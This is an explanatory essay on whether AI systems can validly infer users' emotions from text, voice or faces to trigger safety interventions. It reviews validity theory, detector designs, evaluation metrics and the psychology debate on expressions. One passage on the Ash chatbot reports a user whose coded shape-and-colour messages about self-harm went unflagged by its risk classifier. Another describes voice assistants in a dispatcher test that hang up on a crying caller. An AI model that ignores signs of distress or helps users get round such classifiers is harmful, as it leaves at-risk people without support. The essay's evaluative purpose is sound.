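# How valid is machine-inferred user emotion as a basis for AI safety interventions?

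## How an AI system turns a message or a voice into a safety intervention

In emotion inference, a machine estimates a person's emotional state from what they write, how they speak or how they look. Researchers in affective computing have worked on it for more than three decades. A newer use is to trigger safety interventions, which are changes in an AI system's behaviour meant to prevent harm, such as showing a crisis line, switching the user to a stricter model, refusing a request or alerting another person. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that signs of "acute distress" in a ChatGPT conversation would trigger two interventions, handing the conversation to a slower reasoning model and notifying a teenager's parents.

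Suppose one user says "I'm fine" to a voice assistant in a shaking voice, and another types the same words to a chatbot. The system takes five steps to get from those words to an intervention. It receives a signal, gives it an emotion label, treats the label as evidence of what the user feels, treats that feeling as evidence of danger (a raised chance of serious harm to the user or others), and chooses an action. Any step can fail even if the others work.

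### From "I'm fine" to an action

The typed signal consists of eight characters and whatever came before them in the conversation. The spoken signal also contains pitch, loudness, pace and the tremor. An adequate signal must preserve the cue that every later step depends on, but many voice assistants lose that cue by design. They transcribe the speech, run a language model on the transcript and synthesise a reply, so the model receives the same message from both users. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) point out in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* that such a system cannot act on the voice at all, because transcription discards it.

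The system then assigns an emotion label. The label is valid if it matches what the words or voice express, which in practice means what competent readers or listeners would take them to express. For a typed "I'm fine" on its own, "neutral" is about the best label anyone can give. The spoken version is harder because the words suggest calm and the tremor suggests fear, so the label depends on which the model weights more. In *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing*, Larsen, Das and colleagues (2026) ran three off-the-shelf models, one each for text, audio and faces, on the same utterances from IEMOCAP, a widely used collection of acted conversations. All three models gave the same label for 4.18% of the utterances, and each gave a different label for 54%. The text model often gave "neutral" where the audio model gave sadness or anger. Stronger models would presumably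 agree more often, but a trembling "I'm fine" would produce the same kind of split between text and audio.

Even a correct label for how someone sounds or writes doesn't establish what they feel. A voice can shake from fear, grief, cold, a neurological tremor or climbing stairs, and someone who types "I'm fine" may be well or may be hiding despair. Inferring a feeling from the label requires assuming that people who sound or write a certain way usually have the corresponding feeling, and psychologists dispute how far that is true of any outward expression.

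Even when a system identifies an emotion correctly, it can misjudge whether the user is in danger. Someone whose voice shakes after a funeral is in distress but may be in no danger. In OpenAI's example of the reverse case, a user who has gone two nights without sleep enthusiastically tells the model that they have realised they are invincible and can drive around the clock. A perfect emotion detector would detect high spirits. Inferring danger from an emotion is valid only if, among the product's actual users, feeling that emotion raises the probability of serious harm by enough to matter.

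Finally, the action has to do more good than harm across everyone who receives it, including people the detector flags by mistake, and the system has to actually take it. Bartelds and colleagues tested whether voice systems act on distress, using a scene very close to the example. Each of four commercial systems played an emergency dispatcher calling back after a dropped call, and a synthetic caller said, while crying, that the call was an accident and everything was fine. All four systems closed the call in all five runs, just as they did with a calm caller. The researchers then played the opening clips again and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed. Three of the four answered yes far more often for the crying voice than for the calm one, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus made no mistakes in 40 attempts. A language model given only the transcript never answered yes.

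An instruction to heed the caller's tone, and not to hang up because of the words alone, kept the line open in one of twenty runs. The same kind of instruction worked better in a bank scenario, where three of the four systems escalated a frightened customer's transfer in at least four of five runs. The experiment is small, with one opening clip per condition and five runs each, but it shows that a system can label an emotion correctly when asked and still not use that label when deciding what to do. A good score on emotion recognition is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will respond to a shaking voice.

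### Validity belongs to a use

In measurement theory, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation or use of a score. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane argues that validation applies to the proposed interpretation or use, never to the test itself. Kane's method is to write out the claim as an argument that includes every inference from the test response to the decision, then examine the assumptions behind each inference. The five steps apply this method to emotion inference.

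*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces the same view to the psychologist Samuel Messick, who also named construct under-representation as a threat to validity. This occurs when a test leaves out part of the attribute it is supposed to measure. A detector that works from transcripts under-represents distress when the distress is in the voice. Some theorists object that Messick's definition of validity conflates what a score means with whether anyone should act on it. This objection is fair, and it is a reason to treat the action as a separate step with its own evidence.

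*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) states that an AI developer must demonstrate validity for the claim and use at issue, and cannot infer it from predictive performance alone. It also warns that several indicators may agree because they share a bias. If a model learned from annotators who all hear a shaking voice as fear, its agreement with them is not independent evidence that the speaker is afraid.

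Suppose a detector is right seven times out of ten when it reports distress. If the assistant only softens its reply and asks how the user is doing, the mistaken reports do almost no harm. If the reports go to parents instead, three in ten are false alarms about a child, and some of those children may stop confiding in anyone. The same reading may therefore be valid for the first use but not the second.

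OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative as a contact. Automated monitoring first flags talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. Trained people then review the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour. The contact receives a notice only after this review, and the notice is short and includes none of the chat. Even with human review, OpenAI acknowledges that a notice may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing.

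### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

Felt emotion is what a person feels, expressed emotion is what they show in words, voice or face, and perceived emotion is what an observer thinks they feel. The user with the shaking voice might feel dread, say reassuring words in a trembling voice, and seem frightened to one listener and annoyed to another. Because these can differ, *Modelling Emotions in Face-to-Face Setting* (2025) predicts felt and perceived emotion separately.

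Whether a detector estimates experienced, expressed or perceived emotion depends on the labels its developers used. Third-party labels come from outside annotators, human or machine, and record perceived emotion. First-party labels come from the person who wrote or spoke. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) explains that third-party labels are far more common in research on text because crowdworkers can supply them at scale. Its dataset is unusual in covering all three. It contains 7,200 social media posts by 1,101 people, who labelled both the emotion an event had caused in them and the emotion they put into the post about it. For 1,440 of the posts, readers then tried to reconstruct the writers' answers.

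Some benchmarks involve no felt emotion. In *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 378 clips in which the tone contradicts the words, such as a birthday greeting in a perfunctory voice. A language model invented the scenes and assigned each a "ground-truth" emotion, a speech synthesiser produced the voice, and twelve people discarded the clips in which the intended tone did not come through. The crying caller in the dispatcher test was also synthetic. Clips like these are good evidence of whether a system picks up a tone of voice, but they cannot show whether people who sound that way feel that way, since there was no speaker to feel anything.

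### Categories and dimensions

Researchers write emotion labels in two formats. Categorical labels come from a fixed list, often the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman called basic (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), though some lists have as many as 27. Dimensional labels rate the state on continuous scales, usually valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and arousal or activation (how activated or calm it is). Many schemes add dominance, which is roughly how much in control the person is. The shaking voice might be labeled "fear" in the first format and low valence with high arousal in the second, where anger would get similar ratings.

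Categories are convenient for safety work because a rule can refer to them directly, such as showing a helpline when the system detects fear. Larsen and colleagues grant this but still argue for dimensions because a single word hides disagreement. In IEMOCAP, all annotators chose the same category for only about 20% of utterances, and nearly 25% had no clear majority. Utterances with the same category were also widely scattered on the scales. However, their own results give dimensions mixed support. The audio and face models scored better when they kept only the utterances whose category annotators agreed on, but keeping only those with close agreement on the scales brought no consistent improvement.

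Rating emotion on numerical scales, rather than naming it, makes it possible to measure how far a speaker's voice and words disagree, as when someone says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, estimated valence, arousal and dominance twice for each utterance, once from human ratings of its individual words and once from the sound. They converted the straight-line distance between the two estimates into a probability that the voice and words conflict. They then examined audio language models, which take speech as input directly. With the model held constant, a higher probability of conflict went with higher odds of error whenever the model received the audio. This held for acted sentences, television dialogue and spontaneous monologues.

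### Types of detector

One common design uses a separate classifier, which can trigger an intervention even if the chatbot itself detects no risk. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs a small model that scans active conversations on its website. When the model flags possible suicidal ideation, or a fictional scenario centred on suicide or self-harm, the website shows a banner with helplines for the user's country.

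*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-stage classifier used by Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the paper's six authors work. A fast model first flags any message that might concern suicide or self-injury. Its makers tuned it to miss as few of these as possible, which produces many false alarms. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages and discards the mistakes. If it confirms a risk, the app displays a crisis banner and monitors the chatbot more closely for up to five turns. This arrangement reduces the slower model's work, but a case that the first model misses never reaches the second. One Ash user had agreed a private code with the chatbot, in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. Messages written only in this code did not trigger the classifier, although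 the chatbot interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources.

That episode supports a third design, in which developers train the conversational model itself to recognise trouble and respond to it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports doing this with help from more than 170 clinicians. The company wrote detailed guides to what worrying conversations look like and how to reply well, and trained the model on them. A later change, described in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), added short notes about earlier warning signs, which the system keeps for a limited time and consults only when a serious concern arises. Only such context could distinguish an ordinary typed "I'm fine" from one sent by a user who had talked about wanting to die two days earlier.

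The last group, audio models, is the only one in which the shake in the voice could count directly. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* describes a developer setting called Affective Dialog, which has the model try to respond to the user's tone of voice and emotional expression. This changes the style of the conversation and is not in itself a safeguard. The voice models that OpenAI released in July 2026 do have safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that run during the conversation and can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources or end the call. To evaluate the models on real recordings, OpenAI transcribed the audio, generated replies and graded them. For a second set, it wrote prompts from its safety policies and converted them to speech. In both sets the risk was apparently in the words, and the card reports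 no test in which the tone contradicts the words.

Most of these detectors respond to statements or patterns of behaviour, and emotion is at best incidental to them. Anthropic's classifier and the one in Ash cover suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's guides cover psychosis and mania, suicidal intent, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The companies blur the distinction between emotion and risk when they talk of "distress". A person can set out a plan to die in flat, orderly prose, and a person sobbing over a break-up may have no thought of suicide. Poor results in recognising sadness therefore do not discredit a suicide-risk classifier, nor is a good suicide-risk classifier evidence that machines can tell what people feel.

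### How researchers score a detector

In the Ash study, clinicians read 600 randomly drawn conversations and recorded whether each contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury, without seeing any automated results. The researchers compared the clinicians' judgments with the output of a language model used for auditing, which is separate from the app's two-stage classifier. They ran the auditing model four times on each conversation and counted the conversation as flagged if at least three runs were positive.

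| | Clinicians found risk | Clinicians found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Model did not flag | 0 | 589 | 589 |
| Total | 6 | 594 | 600 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 6 of 6, or 100%. With only six cases, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 54%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the detector does not flag, here 589 of 594, or 99.2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 6 of 11, or 54.5%. It falls as the condition becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity do not change.

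Accuracy is misleading when so few conversations involve risk. A detector that never flagged anyone would be right about 594 of the 600 conversations, or 99%. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and sensitivity. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The auditing model's F1 score is 0.71 for the risk class and almost 1 for the no-risk class, which gives it a macro-F1 of 0.85. The detector that never flags anyone has a macro-F1 of about 0.50.

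Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement one would expect from two raters who assign labels at random but at their actual rates, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

In the table, *p*ₒ is 0.992 and *p*ₑ is 0.972, which gives a kappa of 0.70. The detector that never flags has a kappa of zero.

Agreement scores for emotion labels are usually much lower. *Fuzzy Fingerprinting Encoder Pre-trained Language Models for Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Pereira et al., 2026) calls 0.47 typical for agreement among outside annotators, measured with a version of kappa for several raters. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports 0.21 for agreement between outsiders and the people who wrote the messages in customer-service chats, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic. The two figures come from different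 data, but Bagdon and colleagues found the same ordering within one dataset. Their readers reached a macro-F1 of 0.57 against one another and 0.47 against the writers. A model fine-tuned on the writers' own labels reached 0.51.

Valence and arousal are numbers, so they need a different measure, the concordance correlation coefficient. For predicted scores *x* and annotators' scores *y* it is

CCC = 2 cov(*x*, *y*) / [var(*x*) + var(*y*) + (mean *x* − mean *y*)²].

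The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) equals 1 only if the predictions equal the annotators' ratings. If annotators rate three clips 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for arousal and a model predicts 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the CCC is 0.57 because every prediction is 0.2 too high. This matters for any intervention with a fixed threshold, since a model whose predictions are uniformly too high will trigger it too often.

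El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, used this measure to compare perceived with felt emotion in speech. They trained an audio model on observers' ratings of podcast recordings and tested it on unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated themselves immediately afterwards. For arousal, the model scored 0.48 against observers and 0.03 against the speakers. This is a problem for interventions based on a shaking voice, because arousal is the dimension that sound mainly conveys. On acted conversations, where speakers rated themselves after watching the recordings, the model scored 0.53 against the speakers, perhaps because watching a recording of oneself is partly like observing someone else. On the monologues, models matched speakers' own ratings better for valence than for arousal. Most scored around 0.3, and one language model reached 0.8 on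 the monologues that it had itself judged to matter most to the speaker.

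## Do expressions reveal what people feel?

Psychologists have disputed for about a century whether emotions have characteristic outward signs, and the dispute has mainly concerned photographs of faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for readers who want to apply it, including technology companies. Its five authors came from different theoretical traditions, and some had previously published studies that relied on the methods they criticised in the review.

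### The basic-emotion view

Paul Ekman is the best-known defender of the view that humans evolved a small set of basic emotions, each with a characteristic expression that people everywhere make and recognise. On this view, people lower their brows and tighten their lips when angry, and raise their brows, open their eyes wide and gasp when afraid. Charles Darwin proposed pairings like these in 1872 after studying an anatomist's drawings and a neurologist's photographs.

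The view holds that each emotion has a prototype, a core pattern of muscle movements, and that real expressions vary slightly around it from one occasion to the next. When someone smiles while furious, defenders attribute the smile to something separate from the anger, such as a display rule (a social norm about which feelings to show), a deliberate effort to hide the feeling, or a local "dialect" of expression.

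Much of the early evidence came from Papua New Guinea, where Ekman worked with the Fore, a people with little exposure to Western culture. In one study, researchers read short emotional stories to Fore participants and asked them to show how their faces would look in each situation. American students then watched recordings of nine of them and chose an emotion from a list of six. The students chose the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust, but only 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. Guessing would give about 17%. In other studies, Fore participants usually matched photographs of American-style expressions to the expected stories.

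Observers can agree about what a face means even when the person feels something else. This weakens the argument that *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) attributes to defenders, who use results like these to support a claim about feelings. They reason that if people everywhere recognise an expression, people everywhere must produce it, and if they all produce it, it must be innate. The weak step is the one from recognition to production.

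### Four tests for reading a feeling from a face

An observer cannot see anger directly and has to infer it from a scowl, which Barrett and colleagues call a reverse inference. The observer needs P(anger | scowl), the probability that a person is angry given that they are scowling. Barrett and colleagues set four conditions in their review for trusting such an inference.

Reliability requires that people scowl often when they are angry. This frequency, P(scowl | anger), corresponds to a detector's sensitivity. Specificity requires that people rarely scowl when they are not angry, for instance when they are confused, concentrating or in pain. Generalisability requires both patterns to hold across studies, situations and populations, including people who have had little contact with Western media. Validity requires independent evidence that the scowling person is angry.

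The review used cut-offs for reliability and specificity that researchers sympathetic to the basic-emotion view had helped to set. Rates of 70% to 90% count as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate, 20% to 39% as weak, and anything lower as no support.

Bayes' rule shows how the first two tests combine with the base rate of anger:

P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) P(anger) / [P(scowl | anger) P(anger) + P(scowl | no anger) P(no anger)].

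Even if people scowl when angry far more often than chance would predict, the probability that a scowling person is angry can still be low, either because people also scowl for other reasons or because anger is rare. Most of the studies in the review measured only reliability (how often people make the expected expression when they feel the emotion) and tested it only against chance.

### What faces do during emotions

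The best summary of the evidence on spontaneous expressions is a 2018 meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, which pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The studies exposed people to something that evokes emotion and recorded their faces. The expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, with averages for individual emotions from 11% to 35%. In studies that measured intensity, the correlation between the expression and the emotion averaged 0.31. People scowl in roughly 30% of angry episodes, so a detector that relied on scowls would miss about 70% of them.

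Smiles are also weak evidence of what people feel. Many people take the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of genuine happiness. In two studies that filmed judo fighters, only 8 of 55 winners and 25 of 119 winners smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

There is less evidence on specificity because few studies report how often an expression appears without its emotion, and the results of those that do are discouraging. In one experiment, researchers held down the arms of one-year-olds, which they expected to cause anger. The infants made the supposed anger face 24% of the time, while 54% of them made movements from the surprise face and 25% made movements from the joy face. When a masked stranger approached, more infants showed the joy face than the fear face.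 Display rules, the standard explanation for such a mismatch, cannot explain these results because infants cannot follow them. However, the situations may not have caused the emotions the researchers expected.

That doubt affects the whole field and makes validity the hardest of the four tests. To check whether a scowl reveals anger, a researcher must first know who is angry, and bodily measures can't establish that. Skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same in anger, and it also rises in other emotions. Brain-imaging studies have found patterns that separate emotions within one experiment, but the patterns differ from one experiment to the next. Researchers therefore rely on self-report, which is imperfect because people can misjudge their feelings or lack words for them. No sensor can yet give a safety system the ground truth about what someone feels, so the person's own account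 is the best standard available.

### How the task shapes agreement

Recognition studies report high scores even though spontaneous expressions vary so much, and their methods may help explain why. A 2002 meta-analysis by Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady covered 87 studies and more than 22,000 participants. Average agreement on the expected emotion ranged from 72% to 93% for faces from the viewer's own culture and from 58% to 88% for faces from other cultures. Nearly all of these studies showed posed faces, and 95% used forced choice, in which viewers pick from a short list.

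Forced choice raises agreement in several ways. A viewer who thinks a face looks puzzled cannot give that answer if "puzzled" is not on the list. Viewers can also eliminate words they have already used and learn the intended pairings over repeated trials. Happiness is usually the only pleasant option, so anyone who can tell pleasant from unpleasant will identify every smile "correctly". Barrett and colleagues cite an experiment in which forced choice made viewers appear to recognize even invented emotions with made-up expressive cues. A high score in such a task is therefore weak evidence that the face conveyed the emotion.

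Agreement drops when viewers choose their own words. In a study by Ramprakash Srinivasan and Aleix Martinez, people from several language groups freely labelled faces that resembled the six standard expressions. The expected word or a synonym made up between 25% and 49% of the answers, depending on the face. The faces differed from those in the meta-analysis, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

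Ekman objected to free labelling on the grounds that words capture only part of what a face conveys, researchers have no agreed way of deciding which answers count as synonyms, and emotion words often lack exact translations. These objections are reasonable, and free labelling probably understates what viewers perceive. However, the translation problem also affects forced choice, since its options are words too.

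The task affects results most clearly in small-scale societies. Between 1969 and 1975, forced-choice studies in the South Pacific strongly supported the claim that people everywhere recognize the same emotions in faces. Since 2008, researchers have used freer methods in a wider range of places and have mostly failed to find universal recognition. For example, Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed, gasping face, supposedly the expression of fear, as a threat to attack.

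*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports "little evidence of universal emotion perception" among the Hadza of Tanzania, whose way of life resembles the one in which such expressions supposedly evolved. Participants heard a story and chose between faces. They picked the expected face more often than chance only when it differed from the alternative in valence. When asked for their own labels, they called the scowling face angry 65% of the time, but they often called the frowning, nose-wrinkling and gasping faces angry too. They shared with Western viewers mainly the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant.

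These studies test how people recognize emotions in others' faces, but Barrett and colleagues found no study that systematically measured people's own spontaneous facial movements during emotions in a remote small-scale society. Nobody had therefore tested the claim that expressions are universal in the setting that would provide the strongest test.

The review concludes that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but too inconsistently for anyone to read a person's state from the face alone. The main shortcomings it names are limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which the EU's AI Act later echoed. It does not conclude that faces are meaningless, since a scowl can express anger on a given occasion even though people also show anger in other ways and scowl for other reasons.

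### Professional actors

One reply to the review is that laboratory stimuli are too weak, and that stronger, richer situations would produce the prototypical expressions. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) tested something close to this in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, using 604 photographs from two books by Howard Schatz, who had given well-known actors detailed scenes to play. In one, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche reverses into his motorcycle. According to Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* (2021), the scenes contained no emotion words, so nothing prompted an actor to produce the textbook face for "sad".

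A group of 839 volunteers rated the written scenes for 13 emotions without seeing the photographs, and the researchers gave each scene the emotion with the highest rating. Three trained coders recorded which facial muscles each actor had moved, in standard units called action units. The researchers then compared each pose with the expected expression:

*m* = 2 × (action units in both) / (action units in the pose + action units in the expected expression).

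Scores range from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). For most emotions, the median score was below 0.4, in the weak range. Happiness reached 0.50, and fear and surprise reached 0.44. Awe scored higher, but it had only two scenes. The most intense scenes averaged 0.30, compared with 0.32 for all scenes, so weak stimuli are unlikely to explain the variation.

The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenes, and about half of all scowls occurred in scenes of some other emotion. Le Mau and colleagues treat the second figure as a measure of specificity, but it reflects what detector researchers call precision, which depends on how common anger was among the scenes. Raters had assigned 128 of the 604 scenes to anger, so about 38 anger scenes had scowls. An equal number of scowls among the other 476 scenes would be 8% of them. By this rough calculation, a scowl was nearly four times as likely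 in an anger scene as elsewhere, so it carried information about emotion. Anger scenes made up about a fifth of the photographs, and a scowl meant anger about half the time. If anger were present one time in fifty and nothing else changed, a scowl would mean anger 7% of the time, by Bayes' rule.

The researchers also asked other volunteers to judge the faces, either alone or beside the written scene. Judgments of the face with its scene correlated more closely with judgments of the scene alone (median 0.84) than with judgments of the face alone (0.66). Barrett gives a well-known example of the same effect in *Context Reconsidered*. In a close-up, the tennis player Serena Williams seems to be screaming in terror. The full photograph shows her celebrating a win over her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

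The study is limited by its use of still photographs, which lose the timing that helps viewers interpret an expression. Actors posing for an art book may also avoid the obvious face on purpose. More fundamentally, nobody recorded what the actors felt, so the photographs show only how skilled performers choose to convey an emotion. Even then, the actors used the standard expressions less than half the time.

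### The case for a richer set of expressions

Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner agree that six fixed faces are too few, but they think earlier researchers found weak links between expressions and emotions because they sorted a large, finely graded repertoire into six categories. Cowen and Keltner's alternative, semantic space theory, describes emotions as positions in a continuous space with many dimensions, where awe shades into fear and embarrassment has its own kind of smile.

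Large datasets give this idea some support. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analyses 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to evocative clips, along with their own reports of what they felt. Facial expressions predicted at least 12 dimensions of reported experience, despite very large differences between individuals. This is among the best evidence the defenders have, because it compares people's expressions with their own reported feelings. It shows that faces carry more information about feeling than the six-emotion studies could detect. But a link can be dependable across thousands of people and still be a poor guide to any one of them, so this result doesn't show that anyone could confidently place a particular person on those 12 dimensions.

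*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, a second large study, finds 28 dimensions of facial expression, 21 of which have highly similar meanings to observers across cultures. The 21 include several that matter for safety, such as distress, fear, pain and sadness. They also include 13 of the 16 dimensions that earlier research had found in similar contexts around the modern world. If the result holds, a detector of *perceived* distress could work across countries better than the studies of small-scale societies would suggest, at least among populations that share modern media. The study does not establish whether people who look distressed to observers feel distressed.

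Critics also question how these studies count dimensions. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* describes how Cowen and Keltner began with 34 emotions from existing theories, searched the internet for 2,185 short videos likely to evoke them, and had viewers report their feelings by choosing among the same 34 categories. Barrett and others have suggested that the statistical method then favours recovering the categories the researchers started with. The number of dimensions may therefore depend partly on the study's design. This objection has less force against the finding that faces predict some aspects of reported feeling, because that finding doesn't depend on the exact number of dimensions.

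### Where the camps agree

Very few researchers on either side believe that each emotion always produces the same expression. Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who work in the basic-emotion tradition, wrote in 2017 that "there is no one-to-one correspondence" between particular facial movements or vocal cues and every experience of an emotion. Ekman wrote at length about how people control their faces to suit social norms, and about brief "microexpressions" that he believed escape such control.

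*Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a review of Barrett's popular book, argues that the two sides often talk past each other because they are arguing against different views. Ekman was arguing against anthropologists who thought expressions were pure convention, like words in a language. Any correlation between expressions and emotions above zero refutes that view, and a forced-choice test is good enough to find one. Barrett is arguing against the idea that an expression identifies an emotion, and a correlation well below one is enough to refute it. The true correlations lie in between, so both sides can claim to be right. This explains a good deal of the dispute but understates the disagreement, since Barrett replied that the review had caricatured the position she opposes and that she rejects weaker versions of it too.

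Researchers still disagree about the source of the variation. Basic-emotion theorists hold that an expression has its own meaning, which context adjusts. Barrett argues in *Context Reconsidered* that context helps create the meaning, so a scowl has no emotional meaning without it. If the basic-emotion view is right, engineers can build a good detector of isolated expressions and then correct its output for the situation, but if Barrett is right, training on isolated clips teaches a model the wrong thing from the start. Many commercial products have claimed to read a person's feelings from a single expression, which neither account supports.

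### The same tests for the voice

The voice conveys emotion through prosody (the pitch, loudness, rhythm and quality of speech) and through nonverbal vocalisations such as laughs, sobs and sighs. Research on vocal expression has mostly tested whether listeners recognise an intended emotion, usually one an actor performs.

People do well by that standard. *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis* reports that listeners correctly identified the emotion in posed speech about 60% of the time, including speech in languages they did not know. Guessing would give 20%. If listeners truly recognise the emotion in a share *k* of the clips and guess at random among five options in the rest, then 0.6 = *k* + (1 − *k*)/5, so *k* is 0.5. It would be lower if their guesses were better than random. Listeners also recognised emotions better when the actors expressed them more intensely, which suggests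 that quiet distress would be harder to hear.

*Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition*, a study in Portugal and Guinea-Bissau, summarises earlier work as showing that listeners from every culture recognise most emotions above chance, especially negative ones, but do better with speakers from their own culture. This in-group advantage appears for both prosody and vocalisations. *The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage* describes two possible causes: listeners may try harder with their own group, or people in each culture may learn slightly different ways of sounding angry or sad. If the second is right, effort alone will not remove the disadvantage, and a model trained on one culture's voices would also do worse with voices from other cultures.

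How well people recognise an emotion also depends on the kind of sound they hear. In *Superior Communication of Positive Emotions Through Nonverbal Vocalisations Compared to Speech Prosody*, listeners in two distant cultures recognised most of 22 positive emotions better from brief vocalisations than from speech. If distress follows the same pattern, sobbing is easier to recognise than a slight tremor in "I'm fine", and tests that use a crying caller overstate how well systems detect less obvious distress.

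These studies share the weaknesses of the research on faces. *Cross-cultural decoding of positive and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations* acknowledges that its forced-choice format may have inflated recognition and that acted sounds may be more prototypical than spontaneous ones. Research on faces suggests the second problem could be serious. People's faces match the expected expression far more often when they pose an emotion than when they feel it, and for some emotions posing turns a weak match into a strong one. Posed expressions partly reflect shared beliefs about how emotions look, and posed voices may likewise reflect beliefs about how they sound.

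Evidence on the reliability of spontaneous vocal expression is scarce, but one study suggests that voices may indicate emotion more reliably than faces. Researchers filmed families at home for four days and examined situations likely to make the children angry, such as squabbles with siblings. The children raised their voices in 42% of these situations and whined in about 21%, but scowled in only 16%. As Barrett and colleagues remark, a parent can ignore a child's face more easily than a whine. A rate of 42% just reaches the moderate range. The children also wanted a parent to respond, whereas an adult speaking to a voice assistant may have no such aim.

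A shaking voice has many other possible causes, and people also raise their voices over noise or in excitement, which casts doubt on the specificity of these cues. Studies of small-scale societies provide little evidence on generalisability. When 23 Shuar people in Ecuador matched vocalisations to faces, the results only weakly supported universal recognition, and the researchers had tested them in Spanish, their second language.

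The evidence is again weakest on validity. An actor's recording has an intended emotion but no felt one to recover, so a listener's score of 60% only measures how well they recognized what the actor intended. Studies that ask spontaneous speakers what they felt are much rarer. In one, the monologue experiment by El-Tawil and colleagues, the model's arousal scores were almost unrelated to the speakers' own. This result comes from one model on one dataset, so it isn't conclusive, but it is what we would expect from the research on faces.

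### What this implies for a machine

Software can detect expressions well without being able to detect emotions. By 2016, it agreed with expert coders on more than 90% of facial movements in good laboratory photographs, though less often in everyday images. Barrett told Northeastern University that companies claiming to detect anger have, at best, "algorithms that can probably detect scowling". Similarly, a voice model may detect trembling but not the emotion behind it.

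Better training cannot close the whole gap, because even the best algorithm is limited by the information in its input. If a system must name a speaker's state from a signal *x* alone, the most accurate rule is to choose the state that is most probable given *x*, and that rule is right with probability max P(state | *x*). For example, if half of all scowls accompany anger, a system that receives only "scowl" and answers "anger" will be wrong half the time. More training data can improve the system's calibration, so that it reports a 50% probability of anger, but cannot enable it to tell which scowls accompany anger.

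This limit is easy to overstate, because raw recordings contain timing and fine detail that human coding schemes discard when they reduce a moving face to "scowl" or a voice to "trembling". The study of 45,231 reactions suggests that some of this detail tracks feeling. Nobody knows the maximum accuracy possible from full audio or video, but a model trained only on observers' labels is unlikely to reach it, since its training doesn't reward finding cues that observers miss. If a person hides despair completely and says "I'm fine" in a steady voice, even a full recording contains no evidence of the despair.

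Context can supply some of the information that an expression lacks, because a trembling person may be much more or less likely to be afraid depending on the situation. Barrett and colleagues recommend that researchers follow individuals across many situations and combine face, voice, posture, bodily changes and surroundings. A consumer product has little of this data, and collecting all of it would raise serious privacy concerns. But the product has the conversation, including what the user wrote earlier and how they normally write or sound. It can also ask the user directly, which is impossible in a study of photographs.

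However, the actors study shows only that a scene changes what *observers* think a person feels, and the observers never learned whether they were right. A model that uses context may simply reproduce their assumptions. If a user mentions a parent's funeral, most readers will infer grief, and so will the model, even when the user mainly feels relief.

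## Inferring emotion from text

Text lacks vocal cues such as tremor, so a system must infer emotion from the words and the surrounding conversation. To build most such systems, researchers collect short texts, pay outside annotators to guess which emotions each author is expressing, and train a model to predict those guesses. They then test the model on new texts labeled the same way.

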